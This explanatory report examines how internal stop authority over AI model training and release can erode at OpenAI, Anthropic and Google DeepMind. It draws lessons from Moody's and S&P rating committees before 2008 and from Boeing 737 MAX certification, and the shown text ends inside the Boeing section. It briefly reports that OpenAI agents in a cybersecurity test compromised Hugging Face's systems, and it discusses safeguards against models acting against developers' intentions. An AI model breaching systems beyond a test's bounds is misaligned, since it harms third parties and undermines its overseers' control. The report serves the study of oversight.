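# Early warning signs that internal stop authority at AI developers is eroding

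## What internal stop authority is and who holds it at AI developers

Stop authority is the power of a person or body inside an organisation to delay, restrict or block a product or activity on safety or quality grounds. At companies that build advanced AI models, it rests mostly on documents that the companies wrote themselves. Each of the large developers publishes a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The companies also employ reviewers, meaning anyone whose job includes judging whether a product may proceed. Some reviewers study what a model could help a criminal or a hostile state to do, others test whether it stays within its instructions, and others sit on the committees that read the results.

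Internal stop authority can weaken even if the developer's framework doesn't change. The rules may still give a committee a role after its members have learned that nothing they write will change the launch date. If nobody notices, the first public sign may be an accident, so it matters whether earlier signs exist.

### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the stop authority that written rules grant. Effective authority is what a reviewer can use in practice without others bypassing the reviewer or punishing the attempt. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), a well-known economics paper by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models this distinction with a boss and a subordinate who must pick one project from many, some of them disastrous. At first neither knows which projects are which, but each can put effort into finding out, and they prefer somewhat different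 projects. The boss has the right to decide, and an informed boss picks their own favourite. When only the subordinate is informed, the boss does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, because it is probably tolerable and a blind choice might not be. The subordinate then makes the decision in practice, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

Suppose a chief executive investigates one launch in five thoroughly enough to judge it, and a safety reviewer, working independently, does so for nine in ten. The reviewer's view then settles 72% of launches (0.8 × 0.9). If the chief executive starts investigating half of launches this thoroughly, the figure drops to 45%, even though the rules haven't changed. It probably drops further, because a reviewer whose findings count less often has less reason to investigate.

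So an adviser with no veto can hold a lot of effective authority if the decision-maker relies on the adviser's evidence. Conversely, if the team that wants to launch has all the test results and a reviewer with a full veto has one afternoon to review them, the reviewer is in the position of the uninformed boss and will tend to approve the launch. Aghion and Tirole list overload among the factors that shift real authority towards whoever has the information. Their model barely accounts for fear, but a reviewer can lose a promotion or a job over an unwelcome recommendation, and a definition of effective authority has to allow for that.

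### What an unused veto can mean

If a safety committee has not refused a launch in three years, its veto may be working very well, because product teams have learned what the committee accepts and fix problems before submitting anything. Or the reviewers may have objected a few times, watched the launches go ahead, and given up. Suppose a respected committee has a 70% chance of going a year without a refusal, and a committee that has given up has a 95% chance. A year without refusals is then weak evidence that the committee has given up, raising the odds by a factor of less than 1.4.

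A developer's rules can make refusals rare. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, or recommend extra safeguards or different release conditions, and it is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Even a strong group following that instruction would seldom refuse outright.

A stop that does happen is also hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause and its "great cost and delays to frontier research". Management was evidently able to stop training and willing to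 accept the cost and delays. The pause does not show whether a reviewer could have forced it on an unwilling management, and the announcement does not identify who asked for it or who resisted it.

### Erosion and revision

Erosion is a fall in effective authority, whether or not the written rules change, and it differs from revision, which is a change in the rules. Companies often have good reasons to revise their rules. The early capability thresholds were partly guesses, and people learn to work around a rule that keeps stopping harmless work.

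It can be hard to tell from a policy's text alone whether a rule was changed for good reason or for convenience. In its published version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The next version extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The reason is believable and the overrun was trivial, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient could have made the same change and given the same reason. It is more informative to know whether a product was waiting on the change, who approved it, whether the reviewers wanted it, and whether some other check now serves the old rule's purpose.

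Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a good short version of the test. In it, Anthropic commits to try not to make its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The commitment is only to try, and it covers the goals in the company's published safety roadmap, but it identifies the right kind of change to avoid.

A sincere, openly argued revision can also reduce stop authority. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over rivals, though it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead.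 Even if that argument is right, Anthropic's reviewers have lost a rule they could once have invoked.

### Where a model can be stopped

A frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, first learns from very large amounts of text and other data. It then attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scored well. Next, the developer's staff use it, often to write code and do AI research. Finally, the developer releases it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by the same stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

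During training, someone can refuse to start a run or to let it continue. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about the risk. This would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. OpenAI calls these initial guidelines and is still working on a framework to codify them.

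A narrower rule already applies during training. When OpenAI's automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The specified teams, time limit and default to pausing make this rule unusually concrete for written stop authority.

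Internal use is the easiest stage to overlook because it involves no launch or customers. OpenAI applies its framework to systems that only its staff will use if those systems substantially advance the frontier of capability. It also requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale internal use of models with high cyber capability. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed before. The analysis can therefore appear after the use has begun, so anyone who wants to prevent that use has to act earlier, out of public view.

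Before a model's external release, staff test its dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, reviewers assess the results, and someone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", the top level in its framework, delayed parts of development and release, and then judged the strengthened safeguards sufficient. A company can still restrict or withdraw a model after release, but by then customers have built on it.

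### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the main reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. It assesses each model within the framework's scope and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

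The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above both. OpenAI announced in 2024 that management would brief this committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. This duty applies to directors, but the chief executive can designate someone who is not a director to approve a release.

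OpenAI's advisory group thus has no formal power to block a launch. The rules allow an override, meaning a decision by someone senior to proceed against a reviewer's recorded objection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, bars deployment of a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it refers back to the arrangement above for the details of who decides on deployment. The group does have influence of the kind Aghion and Tirole described, but this depends on the quality of its evidence, so the staffing beneath it matters a good deal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

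At Anthropic, a designated staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what follows for its models. The policy contains no rule for resolving a disagreement between them, or on who appoints or removes the officer. The officer has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisers, but how much more depends on what happens when the officer objects and the chief executive wants to proceed.

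Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing directors, normally receive the decision after the two executives have made it. But both must explicitly approve the risk report when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. The trust can also request an outside review of a report at any time. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation on proposed changes to the framework and the chief executive or a delegate then decides, as with other decisions.

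Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spreads stop authority across several councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework left suitable corporate bodies to approve response plans once a model approaches a dangerous capability, such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. That version did not specify which council makes the final decision and had no counterpart to Anthropic's officer, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whose authority to watch. A September 2025 revision extended safety case reviews from external launches to some large internal deployments.

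### Why a commercial boom strains the arrangement

All three structures depend on senior people listening to reviewers even when doing so is expensive, and a boom makes it more expensive. Stopping a training run leaves costly hardware and staff idle, and delaying a release gives up revenue. Safeguards cost money even when nothing is stopped. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it watches. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the boss follows an informed subordinate only while their interests are reasonably close, and those interests diverge as delay becomes more expensive. Investors may add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report by The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor told Axios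 the warnings were credible.

The volume of models to review is a less visible problem. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever", and it turned to automated evaluations that can keep up, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check them. This is a sensible response to the workload, but it means that a reviewer may see a summary of scores where an earlier reviewer would have run the experiment. A reviewer who cannot check the evidence gradually becomes more likely to approve.

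Competitors also affect internal stop authority. Anthropic says it fears that if careful developers pause alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Even with those conditions, another company's release can reduce the safeguards an OpenAI reviewer is entitled to demand.

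None of this makes erosion inevitable, and OpenAI's 2026 pause came in the middle of the boom. Rating agencies, aircraft makers and drug regulators are useful comparisons because they also relied on internal reviewers to say no under pressure from customers, managers or deadlines, and later investigations revealed what those reviewers wrote and said at the time. Drug regulators sell nothing, so their record also helps separate the effects of hierarchy and deadlines from those of profit.

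## Credit rating committees at Moody's and Standard and Poor's, 2000 to 2007

A credit rating agency publishes opinions on whether borrowers will repay. Its analysts have stop authority because they can decline to rate a security, or rate it so low that few investors will buy it. At Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, the analysts who rated complex securities used that power less and less between 2000 and 2007, while the committees that formally held it went on meeting and voting. In July 2007 Moody's and its main rival, Standard and Poor's, began mass downgrades of mortgage securities, which helped to set off a financial crisis. The record is unusually detailed because official investigators later collected testimony and internal emails.

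### What a rating committee decided

The securities at issue were claims on the income from pools of loans or bonds. An investment bank assembled a pool and sold the claims in layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first, so losses reached it last. If investors put $100 million into a pool and the top tranche accounts for $75 million, the pool can lose $25 million before that tranche loses anything. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, was a deal of this type whose pool often consisted of tranches from earlier deals backed by home mortgages. The highest rating, AAA, was supposed to mark the safest tranche. Investors accept less interest on safe securities, so a larger AAA tranche made a deal cheaper to finance. The bank that arranged the deal also paid for the rating, and it could take its next deal to another agency.

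A rating committee decided whether each tranche deserved the rating the bank had requested. Yuri Yoshizawa of Moody's described the procedure in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing record with internal documents attached. An analyst presented the deal, every member had an equal vote, and the most senior members voted last so that they would not sway the junior ones.

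*Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010) describes the work behind those votes. Michalek was a lawyer in the Moody's group that rated CDOs. In New York, the group normally assigned two analysts to each deal. One checked the bank's mathematical model, and the other, a lawyer, checked that the contracts matched it. Ten lines of a bank's summary could become fifteen pages of contract, and a misplaced decimal could change the obligation. The committee usually met once before the bank agreed a price with investors and again before the deal closed. The bank could change little after pricing, so an analyst with a serious objection had to raise it before then.

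When Michalek arrived in 1999, the group could refuse to rate a deal because the method for assessing it was unsettled or because its purpose was suspiciously unclear. Whether Standard and Poor's had agreed to rate the same deal was "not particularly relevant, in those days".

### The spin-off and the market-share target

*Testimony of Mark Froeba* (2010) dates the change at Moody's to 2000, when the company separated from its parent, Dun & Bradstreet, and its senior managers could for the first time receive shares and options in Moody's itself. Froeba had joined the CDO group as a lawyer in 1997 and later led the team that rated CDOs made of corporate loans. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when he started, analysts most feared helping to assign a wrong rating, but by 2007 they most feared being singled out for costing Moody's market share or upsetting a client.

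Stock-based pay spread to lower-ranking staff. Michalek told the senators that in about 2006 a larger part of analysts' pay became deferred compensation, which gave them more reason to care whether the company met its revenue targets. Much of that revenue came from their own work. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the business line for CDOs backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), reported that the CDO group brought in more than $200 million in the first half of 2007, about a fifth of the agency's total (*Statement of Eric Kolchinsky*, 2010).

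Managers also had market share targets. According to a December 2003 internal email in the record of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the CDO group had 96% of the market for the year, against a target of 95%. Managing directors regularly received emails listing the deals that Moody's had not rated, and had to explain each one. Kolchinsky describes an "unspoken understanding" that a manager who lost market share would lose their job. Yoshizawa disagreed. Her area had held only 20 to 30% of its market for years, and she testified that she had to be able to explain the figure but that nobody told her to raise it.

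Nobody has produced an instruction to lower standards. "There was never an explicit directive to subordinate rating quality to market share," Froeba said, and Kolchinsky also knew of none. An auditor looking for such an order would have found no problem. The witnesses instead describe worsening personal consequences for refusing, which began with the banks' opinions of individual analysts.

### Reviewers whom the banks did not want

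Brian Clarkson took charge of all complex securities at Moody's after the spin-off, and later became president of the rating business. He and a colleague visited the investment banks that gave the CDO group most of its work. According to Froeba, they invited the banks to identify "problem" managers and analysts. Moody's had a fair reason to ask, since it had a reputation for arrogance and clients can reasonably expect their calls to be returned. Froeba also says that nobody seems to have lost a job directly because of the feedback.

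Clarkson then called in the group's lawyers one at a time. He told Michalek that the banks had named him as one of the more "difficult" analysts, with a reputation for making "too many" comments on contracts. Clarkson said he had fired another manager after similar complaints, and asked Michalek to convince him not to do the same again. Michalek kept his job, but his bonus shrank that year and his promotion came late. Although his written powers had not changed, Michalek says that he then cut his comments drastically wherever he could, and that colleagues noticed.

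Some banks went further and asked Moody's not to assign him to their deals. He names Credit Suisse First Boston and Goldman Sachs, and understood that Lehman Brothers and UBS had asked too. Goldman praised his thoroughness when it made the request. He never worked on CDOs for those banks again. He noticed that the complaints were nearly always about his manner, which the banks called abrasive or aggressive, and never seemed to come from banks whose contracts already met the standards he was asking for. If his manner had been the real problem, some of those banks should have complained too.

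Moody's management said it moved lawyers between banks to bring "fresh eyes" and prevent an analyst from growing too close to a client. That is a sound principle, but if the rotation doesn't continue, the
explanation looks like a pretext. At Moody's, the rotation stopped after the first round of moves. Managers went back to assigning lawyers as they became free, except that they honoured a bank's request for or against a particular lawyer whenever they could.

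Yoshizawa testified that she could not remember removing an analyst because a bank had complained. When Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, pressed her, she agreed that she might have assigned someone else to the bank's next deal. She said she did this to protect analysts from abuse, and sometimes sent a more senior person who could push back better. Asked whether the bank had got what it wanted, she said, "They may have succeeded in that instance". Froeba disputes her first statement. He says Yoshizawa replaced and then fired an analyst after a banker's complaints, although the replacement found that the original work had been right. According to Froeba, both analysts described the case to him separately.

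Her protective motive may have been sincere, but the effect on the reviewer's authority is the same. Bankers who shout at a strict analyst get a different one next time, and the other analysts can see that.

### More deals, fewer eyes

In 1999 the CDO group had seven lawyers and rated 40 to 60 deals, or six to nine per lawyer. In 2006 it had about twelve lawyers and rated more than 600 deals, or at least 50 per lawyer. These are Michalek's figures, and the 2006 average overstates each lawyer's workload because a growing number of deals by then had no lawyer at all. New York usually assigned two analysts to a deal, but in Michalek's last two years it assigned only one to more and more of them. In London and Paris one analyst was the norm, and a single overstretched lawyer in London answered legal questions.

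A mathematician working as an analyst might have to argue alone, by telephone, with a partner from a major law firm about a contract of up to 280 pages. Such analysts raised few comments on the drafting and sometimes none. The committee still heard a presentation and voted, but it had lost one of its two sources of information about the deal. In the terms of the Aghion and Tirole paper discussed earlier, the committee kept the right to decide after the knowledge had moved to the bank.

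Every lawyer in the group had once interviewed every job candidate, and the group considered only people with at least four years of experience. By 2007 managers were choosing less experienced lawyers with little input from the rest of the group. Froeba alleges that Moody's hired more new graduates who needed work visas and would therefore be reluctant to make trouble. He offers no document to support this, and fast-growing companies also hire junior staff for ordinary reasons.

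### Precedent and the burden of proof

With so little time per deal, the lawyers, including Michalek, began asking each bank to mark how its contracts differed from those of a recent deal that Moody's had already rated, so that they could read only the changes. This was sensible for a series of nearly identical deals, provided that somebody had read the first one closely.

One colleague, whom Michalek calls Lawyer X, had a reputation for skipping large sections of the contracts. Banks learned this and began to request Lawyer X. They also began to choose the precedents, picking deals that Lawyer X had approved. A careful reviewer then had to explain to a manager why a contract that Moody's had accepted a few weeks earlier was no longer good enough.

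CDO investors needed a way to dismiss the firm that managed the pool, and after long discussion the Moody's lawyers agreed that ordinary negligence should be sufficient grounds. Many banks refused to accept this "unless everyone accepts it". Eventually a banker would produce a recent deal that required "gross" negligence, which is much harder to show, and Lawyer X had usually reviewed that deal. The lawyer on the new deal then had to persuade a manager without legal training that keeping the word "gross" out of the contract was worth a fight with a client.

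In a footnote to this story, Michalek writes that the burden of proof had shifted under Clarkson. The only managing director in the group who was a lawyer had recognised before the others that anyone who wanted to say "no" now had first "to prove that the requested rating couldn't be assigned". Previously, the bank had to convince the analysts that the deal deserved its rating.

Moody's was rating a great many new kinds of security. The data on a new kind of security often cannot prove either side of a dispute right, and then whoever bears the burden of proof loses. Switching that burden might make little difference for a familiar security with decades of repayment data, because the evidence would settle most disputes regardless of who had to make the case.

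The change also meant that an analyst who raised a legal risk that proved harmless looked like an obstacle to revenue, while one who kept quiet about a real risk could suffer just as badly later. Michalek says the safest course was to wait until another lawyer confirmed the problem, which works poorly when each deal has at most one lawyer.

When a bank would not fix a known weakness in a deal, managers at Moody's sometimes eased the conflict by in effect waiving the requirement, in return for the banker's spoken promise not to treat the deal as a precedent. The bank would soon return and ask for its second deal to be "exactly like deal #1".

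Michalek, Froeba and Kolchinsky all lost their positions in the CDO group in late 2007, so they may remember events in a way that favours them. But emails written before the outcome was known support what they say about precedent. In May 2006 a Moody's analyst worried that a bank was exploiting the "light" review and the "growing sense of 'precedent'". Another warned that October that the bank would use Moody's concessions against it. Both emails are in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations exhibits.

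### Over the committee's head

In the summer of 2007, Froeba and two colleagues were working on a proposed amendment to a CDO made of corporate loans. The hedge fund managing the CDO wanted to buy many more land loans, which the contract capped at 5% of the pool. These loans finance undeveloped commercial property and usually bring in no cash until someone builds on it or sells it. The amendment needed a rating committee's approval. Two of the three analysts sat on that committee, and all three were trying to stop the increase or at least limit it.

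A banker telephoned Gus Harris, a senior manager who had left the CDO group, to complain that the analysts were asking for something that would "raise a red flag for investors and the other rating agencies". Harris called the analysts to his office to discuss whether they really needed it.

The analysts refused to discuss the merits. Froeba asked whether the meeting was a rating committee, and on what basis Harris was entitled to join one. Harris defended the meeting vigorously. Froeba says the banker's attempt did no harm in the end.

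The committee kept its formal authority in this case, but that took three experienced people who knew the rule and were willing to use it to challenge a senior manager. Froeba describes such appeals as routine and doubts that they all ended this well. A recent graduate working alone would have found it much harder to challenge the manager.

A second dispute ended differently. Moody's in Europe had begun to assess individual company loans more carefully and found them weaker than expected, which made the CDOs containing them look riskier. The European team responded by changing the table that converts each loan's rating into a number for the model. The table was based on decades of default records, and Froeba compares altering it to altering the periodic table. His New York team learned of the change from a banker who wanted the same treatment, and then spent about eighteen months trying to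 get it corrected. In November 2007 a test on ten CDOs found most of the ratings one and a half to two notches, or steps on the rating scale, too high. Managers had these results and still kept the new table. When Froeba asked whether this meant that the old table was not coming back, one of them replied, "Moody's has a business to run." A few weeks later Moody's eliminated his job. Froeba believes the European team made the change to protect market share, but this is his inference.

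### The survey that management heard

Moody's periodically ran the Business Effectiveness Survey, in which employees could criticise their superiors anonymously. Froeba says that Clarkson visited the groups in person after one round. Clarkson told them junior analysts had complained that concern for market share and revenue was increasingly displacing accurate analysis, and he assured everyone that this was not so.

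Froeba recalls no attempt to find out what caused the complaints, and no change in the practices that prompted them. He thinks the visit made matters worse because staff learned that management knew about the complaints and meant to carry on. He does not say when the visit took place. The Senate exhibits include a staff survey from 2002 and a presentation of the 2005 survey results to the CDO group in April 2006, more than a year before the mass downgrades.

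The anonymous complaint about pressure was specific, and Moody's could have checked it by comparing the ratings with its own models' output. The complaint alone does not establish that any rating was wrong, and junior staff in a busy office complain about many things.

### The gap between the model and the rating

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs rated by a leading agency. The agency's model estimated how much of each pool might default in a crisis severe enough to test a AAA rating, and this implied a maximum size for the AAA tranche. On average, the tranche the agency approved was 12.1% larger than that maximum.

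Committees could have had good reasons for the gap. Agencies always said that committees used judgement as well as models, and a good committee might know something the model left out, such as an especially able manager or extra protection against losses. Griffin and Tang tested explanations of this sort and found that they accounted for little of the gap. They also found that the smaller the AAA tranche the model supported, the more the agency added to it. One would expect this pattern if banks needed a AAA tranche of a certain size to make a deal profitable, and committees helped weaker pools reach that size.

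Deals that received large adjustments were later downgraded more severely than the rest. If the adjustments had reflected sound private knowledge, those deals should have held up about as well as the others. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007 about 91% of the CDOs rated AAA met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down.

These figures cannot show whether committee members were afraid or honestly too optimistic, since either could have produced the gap. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined whether banks took each deal to whichever agency viewed it favorably, or whether the agencies adjusted their ratings to match each other. If the agencies had judged independently, tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and Standard and Poor's would have passed two separate tests and should have been safer than tranches with one AAA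 rating, but they defaulted more often. The agencies also made upward adjustments beyond their own models when the competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which honest optimism does not obviously explain.

This fits Froeba's complaint that, wherever there was competition, Moody's best answer could never be much better than its competitors' worst. He also says that ratings stayed accurate where Moody's faced no competitive threat, and that most CDOs made of corporate loans came through the crisis well. If he is right, the agency's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how free its analysts were to refuse a rating, because the failures were concentrated where refusing would have lost the most business.

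### Models that arrived late at Standard and Poor's

The best evidence from Standard and Poor's concerns its rating models. A stricter model requires a larger cushion against losses, which makes the riskiest deals unprofitable. Delaying its introduction therefore removes a stop without anyone overruling a reviewer.

Frank Raiter ran home-mortgage ratings at Standard and Poor's from 1995 to 2005. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the model in use from 1996 was based on about 250,000 loans, and its successor, from 2002 or 2003, on about 650,000. His team then gathered data on 2.8 million loans for a new version. By early 2004, a preliminary analysis suggested that the existing model was underestimating the risk of some subprime loans and some "Alt-A" loans, which needed little documentation. Management did not fund the staff and computing needed to finish the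 new version, although Raiter says that revenue in his area had grown tenfold in a decade. The agency adjusted the old model in March 2005, and Raiter left the following month.

In an email that March, Frank Parisi, a researcher who had worked on the models, gave a commercial reason for the delay, which a staff shortage alone could also explain. He wrote that the new version could have come out months earlier if the agency had not needed to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A figures "to preserve market share". Susan Barnes, who had received the email and later led the mortgage group, told the senators that this was Parisi's interpretation, but she agreed that market share was "a factor at that time for people to consider".

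In July 2006 the agency made its mortgage model much stricter. Barnes said the protection required for an average subprime deal rose by 50%. But the agency did not apply the new model to securities it had already rated, so a bond from 2005 could keep a rating that an identical new bond would not have received. Peter D'Erchia, who ran the monitoring of old ratings, defended the practice. His staff saw each month which borrowers had stopped paying, and he thought using a different method from the original analysts gave the agency a second check. But missed payments take time to appear, and a better model can give warning before they do. Raiter said upper management had resisted re-rating because it would make ratings less stable and could reduce revenue.

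Levin described a similar delay with the CDO model. He said the agency had revised it by the summer of 2005 but then held it back for more than a year while staff debated how to justify not using it on existing deals.

The monitoring group was short of people as well. In February 2007 its head of mortgage securities, Ernestine Warner, wrote, "We do not have the resources to support what we are doing now." D'Erchia had offered her four or five new recruits, who would start in August. He testified that he moved other staff across in the meantime and that the coverage was adequate. He also acknowledged disagreeing with his superior over how fast to downgrade subprime securities. His superior gave him a poor evaluation, though he said he was not sure whether the dispute was the reason.

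Raiter said bankers put less pressure on his analysts than on those who rated CDOs, because Standard and Poor's distributed its mortgage model and every bank got the same answer from it. This suggests that distributing the model was a partial remedy. It left little room to press for a different answer on an individual deal, but pressure could still reach the people who decided when to update the model.

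### The agencies' defence

Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told the senators that he was not satisfied with how the ratings had performed. He said the main cause was that Moody's, like most of the market, failed to foresee how far and how fast house prices would fall and how sharply banks would then cut off credit. He said that Moody's had been writing about looser lending since 2003 and had steadily raised its requirements. By 2006, half the mortgages in a subprime pool would have had to default, with half the value of each home lost, before a AAA security lost any money. That is a loss of about a quarter of the pool, far more than in any of the previous four property recessions.

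Kathleen Corbet, president of Standard and Poor's from 2004 to 2007, also blamed assumptions that had not matched what happened. She said that only committees of experienced analysts decided ratings, that they worked free of undue pressure, meaning pressure to reach a conclusion for reasons other than the evidence, and that she had never sat in on one. Yoshizawa said she had felt no undue pressure over market share herself. According to Michalek, Clarkson argued that if Moody's produced perfect ratings, it would not get to rate the deals and could do no good at all.

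The defence that the agencies misread the housing market explains a great deal. By 2010 more than 90% of the subprime mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk, the grades below investment quality. Timid contract review at Moody's cannot account for a collapse on that scale. The CDO group accepted the ratings on the underlying mortgage securities without rechecking them, so lawyers more willing to object would still have relied on inaccurate ratings. But a forecasting error does not explain why a strict analyst stopped receiving a bank's deals, or why the approved tranches were larger than the agency's own model allowed. There is strong evidence that reviewers lost effective authority, but it is still uncertain how much of the damage resulted from that loss and how much from an honest forecasting error.

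### Rules that later protected analysts

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of registered rating agencies. It also required agencies to review an analyst's work when the analyst left for a company whose securities they had helped rate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the agencies, had already barred people who determine ratings from negotiating fees. In 2014 it added rules to separate ratings from sales and marketing.

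European law was more specific about how analysts work. A 2009 regulation forbids agencies to tie an analyst's pay to revenue from the companies he or she rates. It also limits how long a lead analyst may cover the same company, generally to four years. This time limit applies the "fresh eyes" principle to strict and lenient analysts alike, and gives a client's complaint less influence over when an analyst is moved.

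Levin said at the 2010 hearing that Standard and Poor's had recently adopted a policy of retesting existing ratings within a year of changing a model. Such a policy would have required the agency to retest existing ratings after its 2006 model update.

None of these reforms changed who pays for most ratings. Kolchinsky warned in 2010 that agencies taking conservative positions were already losing business. In September 2007, he had learned that Moody's was about to downgrade subprime securities severely but was still using the old grades to rate CDOs that contained them. He thought issuing those ratings would be securities fraud. His manager declined to act, so he went to someone more senior, and Moody's changed its procedure within weeks. In late October it moved him to a smaller job with less pay, which he believes was retaliation. Moody's acknowledged that the September situation had been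 a "problem".

### What was visible before July 2007, and to whom

Managers at Moody's could see almost all of this. They received the banks' requests to exclude particular analysts, decided how many people to put on each deal, and had heard the survey results. They also had data that no outsider could have assembled. In late 2002 or early 2003, Michalek compared the later rating changes on his own deals with those on Lawyer X's, and found that Lawyer X's deals had done markedly worse. He thought his review might have helped, he might have been lucky, or the most aggressive banks might have sought out Lawyer X. Whatever the reason, one analyst using basic statistics had found a warning sign more than four years before the crash. He did not know whether the company had ever made such a comparison itself.

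An auditor relying on documents would have had more difficulty. Kolchinsky, citing a former head of compliance, says Moody's had an unofficial policy of keeping controversial matters off paper and out of email. Market-share figures were an exception, because managers needed them.

The banks had helped choose the analysts and the precedents, so they knew which analysts were strict and which precedents were weak, and they had no reason to tell anyone.

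Investors and regulators had far less information. They could read the agencies' published methods, and a specialist could notice when these loosened. Arturo Cifuentes, who had left Moody's in 1999, pointed out at a CDO conference at the end of 2006 how quickly the agencies were changing their assumptions. He later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had found the speed a little suspicious, and that one change, to the estimate of how likely loans are to go bad together, amounted to a relaxation of standards. Doubts had reached Standard and Poor's even earlier, in March 2005, when an internal email carried the subject line "Wachovia Report Cites Questions Of S&P's Integrity". But the figures on the gap between model and rating appeared only in 2012, and the analysts' accounts of complaints and removals emerged mainly after they had left. Few investors seem to have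 asked. Kolchinsky told the subcommittee that his group would have treated an investor who called as a client, like the banks, but that investors never called.

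## Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX by Boeing's own engineers

Moody's analysts worked for a company that the banks paid, but many of the people who decide whether a new Boeing design meets American safety rules work for Boeing itself. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relied on such employees when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

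Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall. MCAS countered this by moving a surface on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings and MCAS kept pushing the nose down, more than 20 times in the Indonesian crash.

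The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what happened when engineers objected. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Its judgements are harsh, but much of it is based on Boeing's own emails and on interviews with the managers involved.

### Reviewers on the manufacturer's payroll

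Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries do it too. The agency has limited staff, and a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than a regulator's can. The safety record also seemed to support the practice, since American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

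A programme established in 2005 changed who chose the reviewers. Previously the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the programme, the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company appoints and manages its own reviewers, now called unit members, with little FAA involvement. Boeing supervised and paid about 1,500 unit members. The FAA office that oversaw them had about two dozen engineers, or one for every sixty or so unit members.

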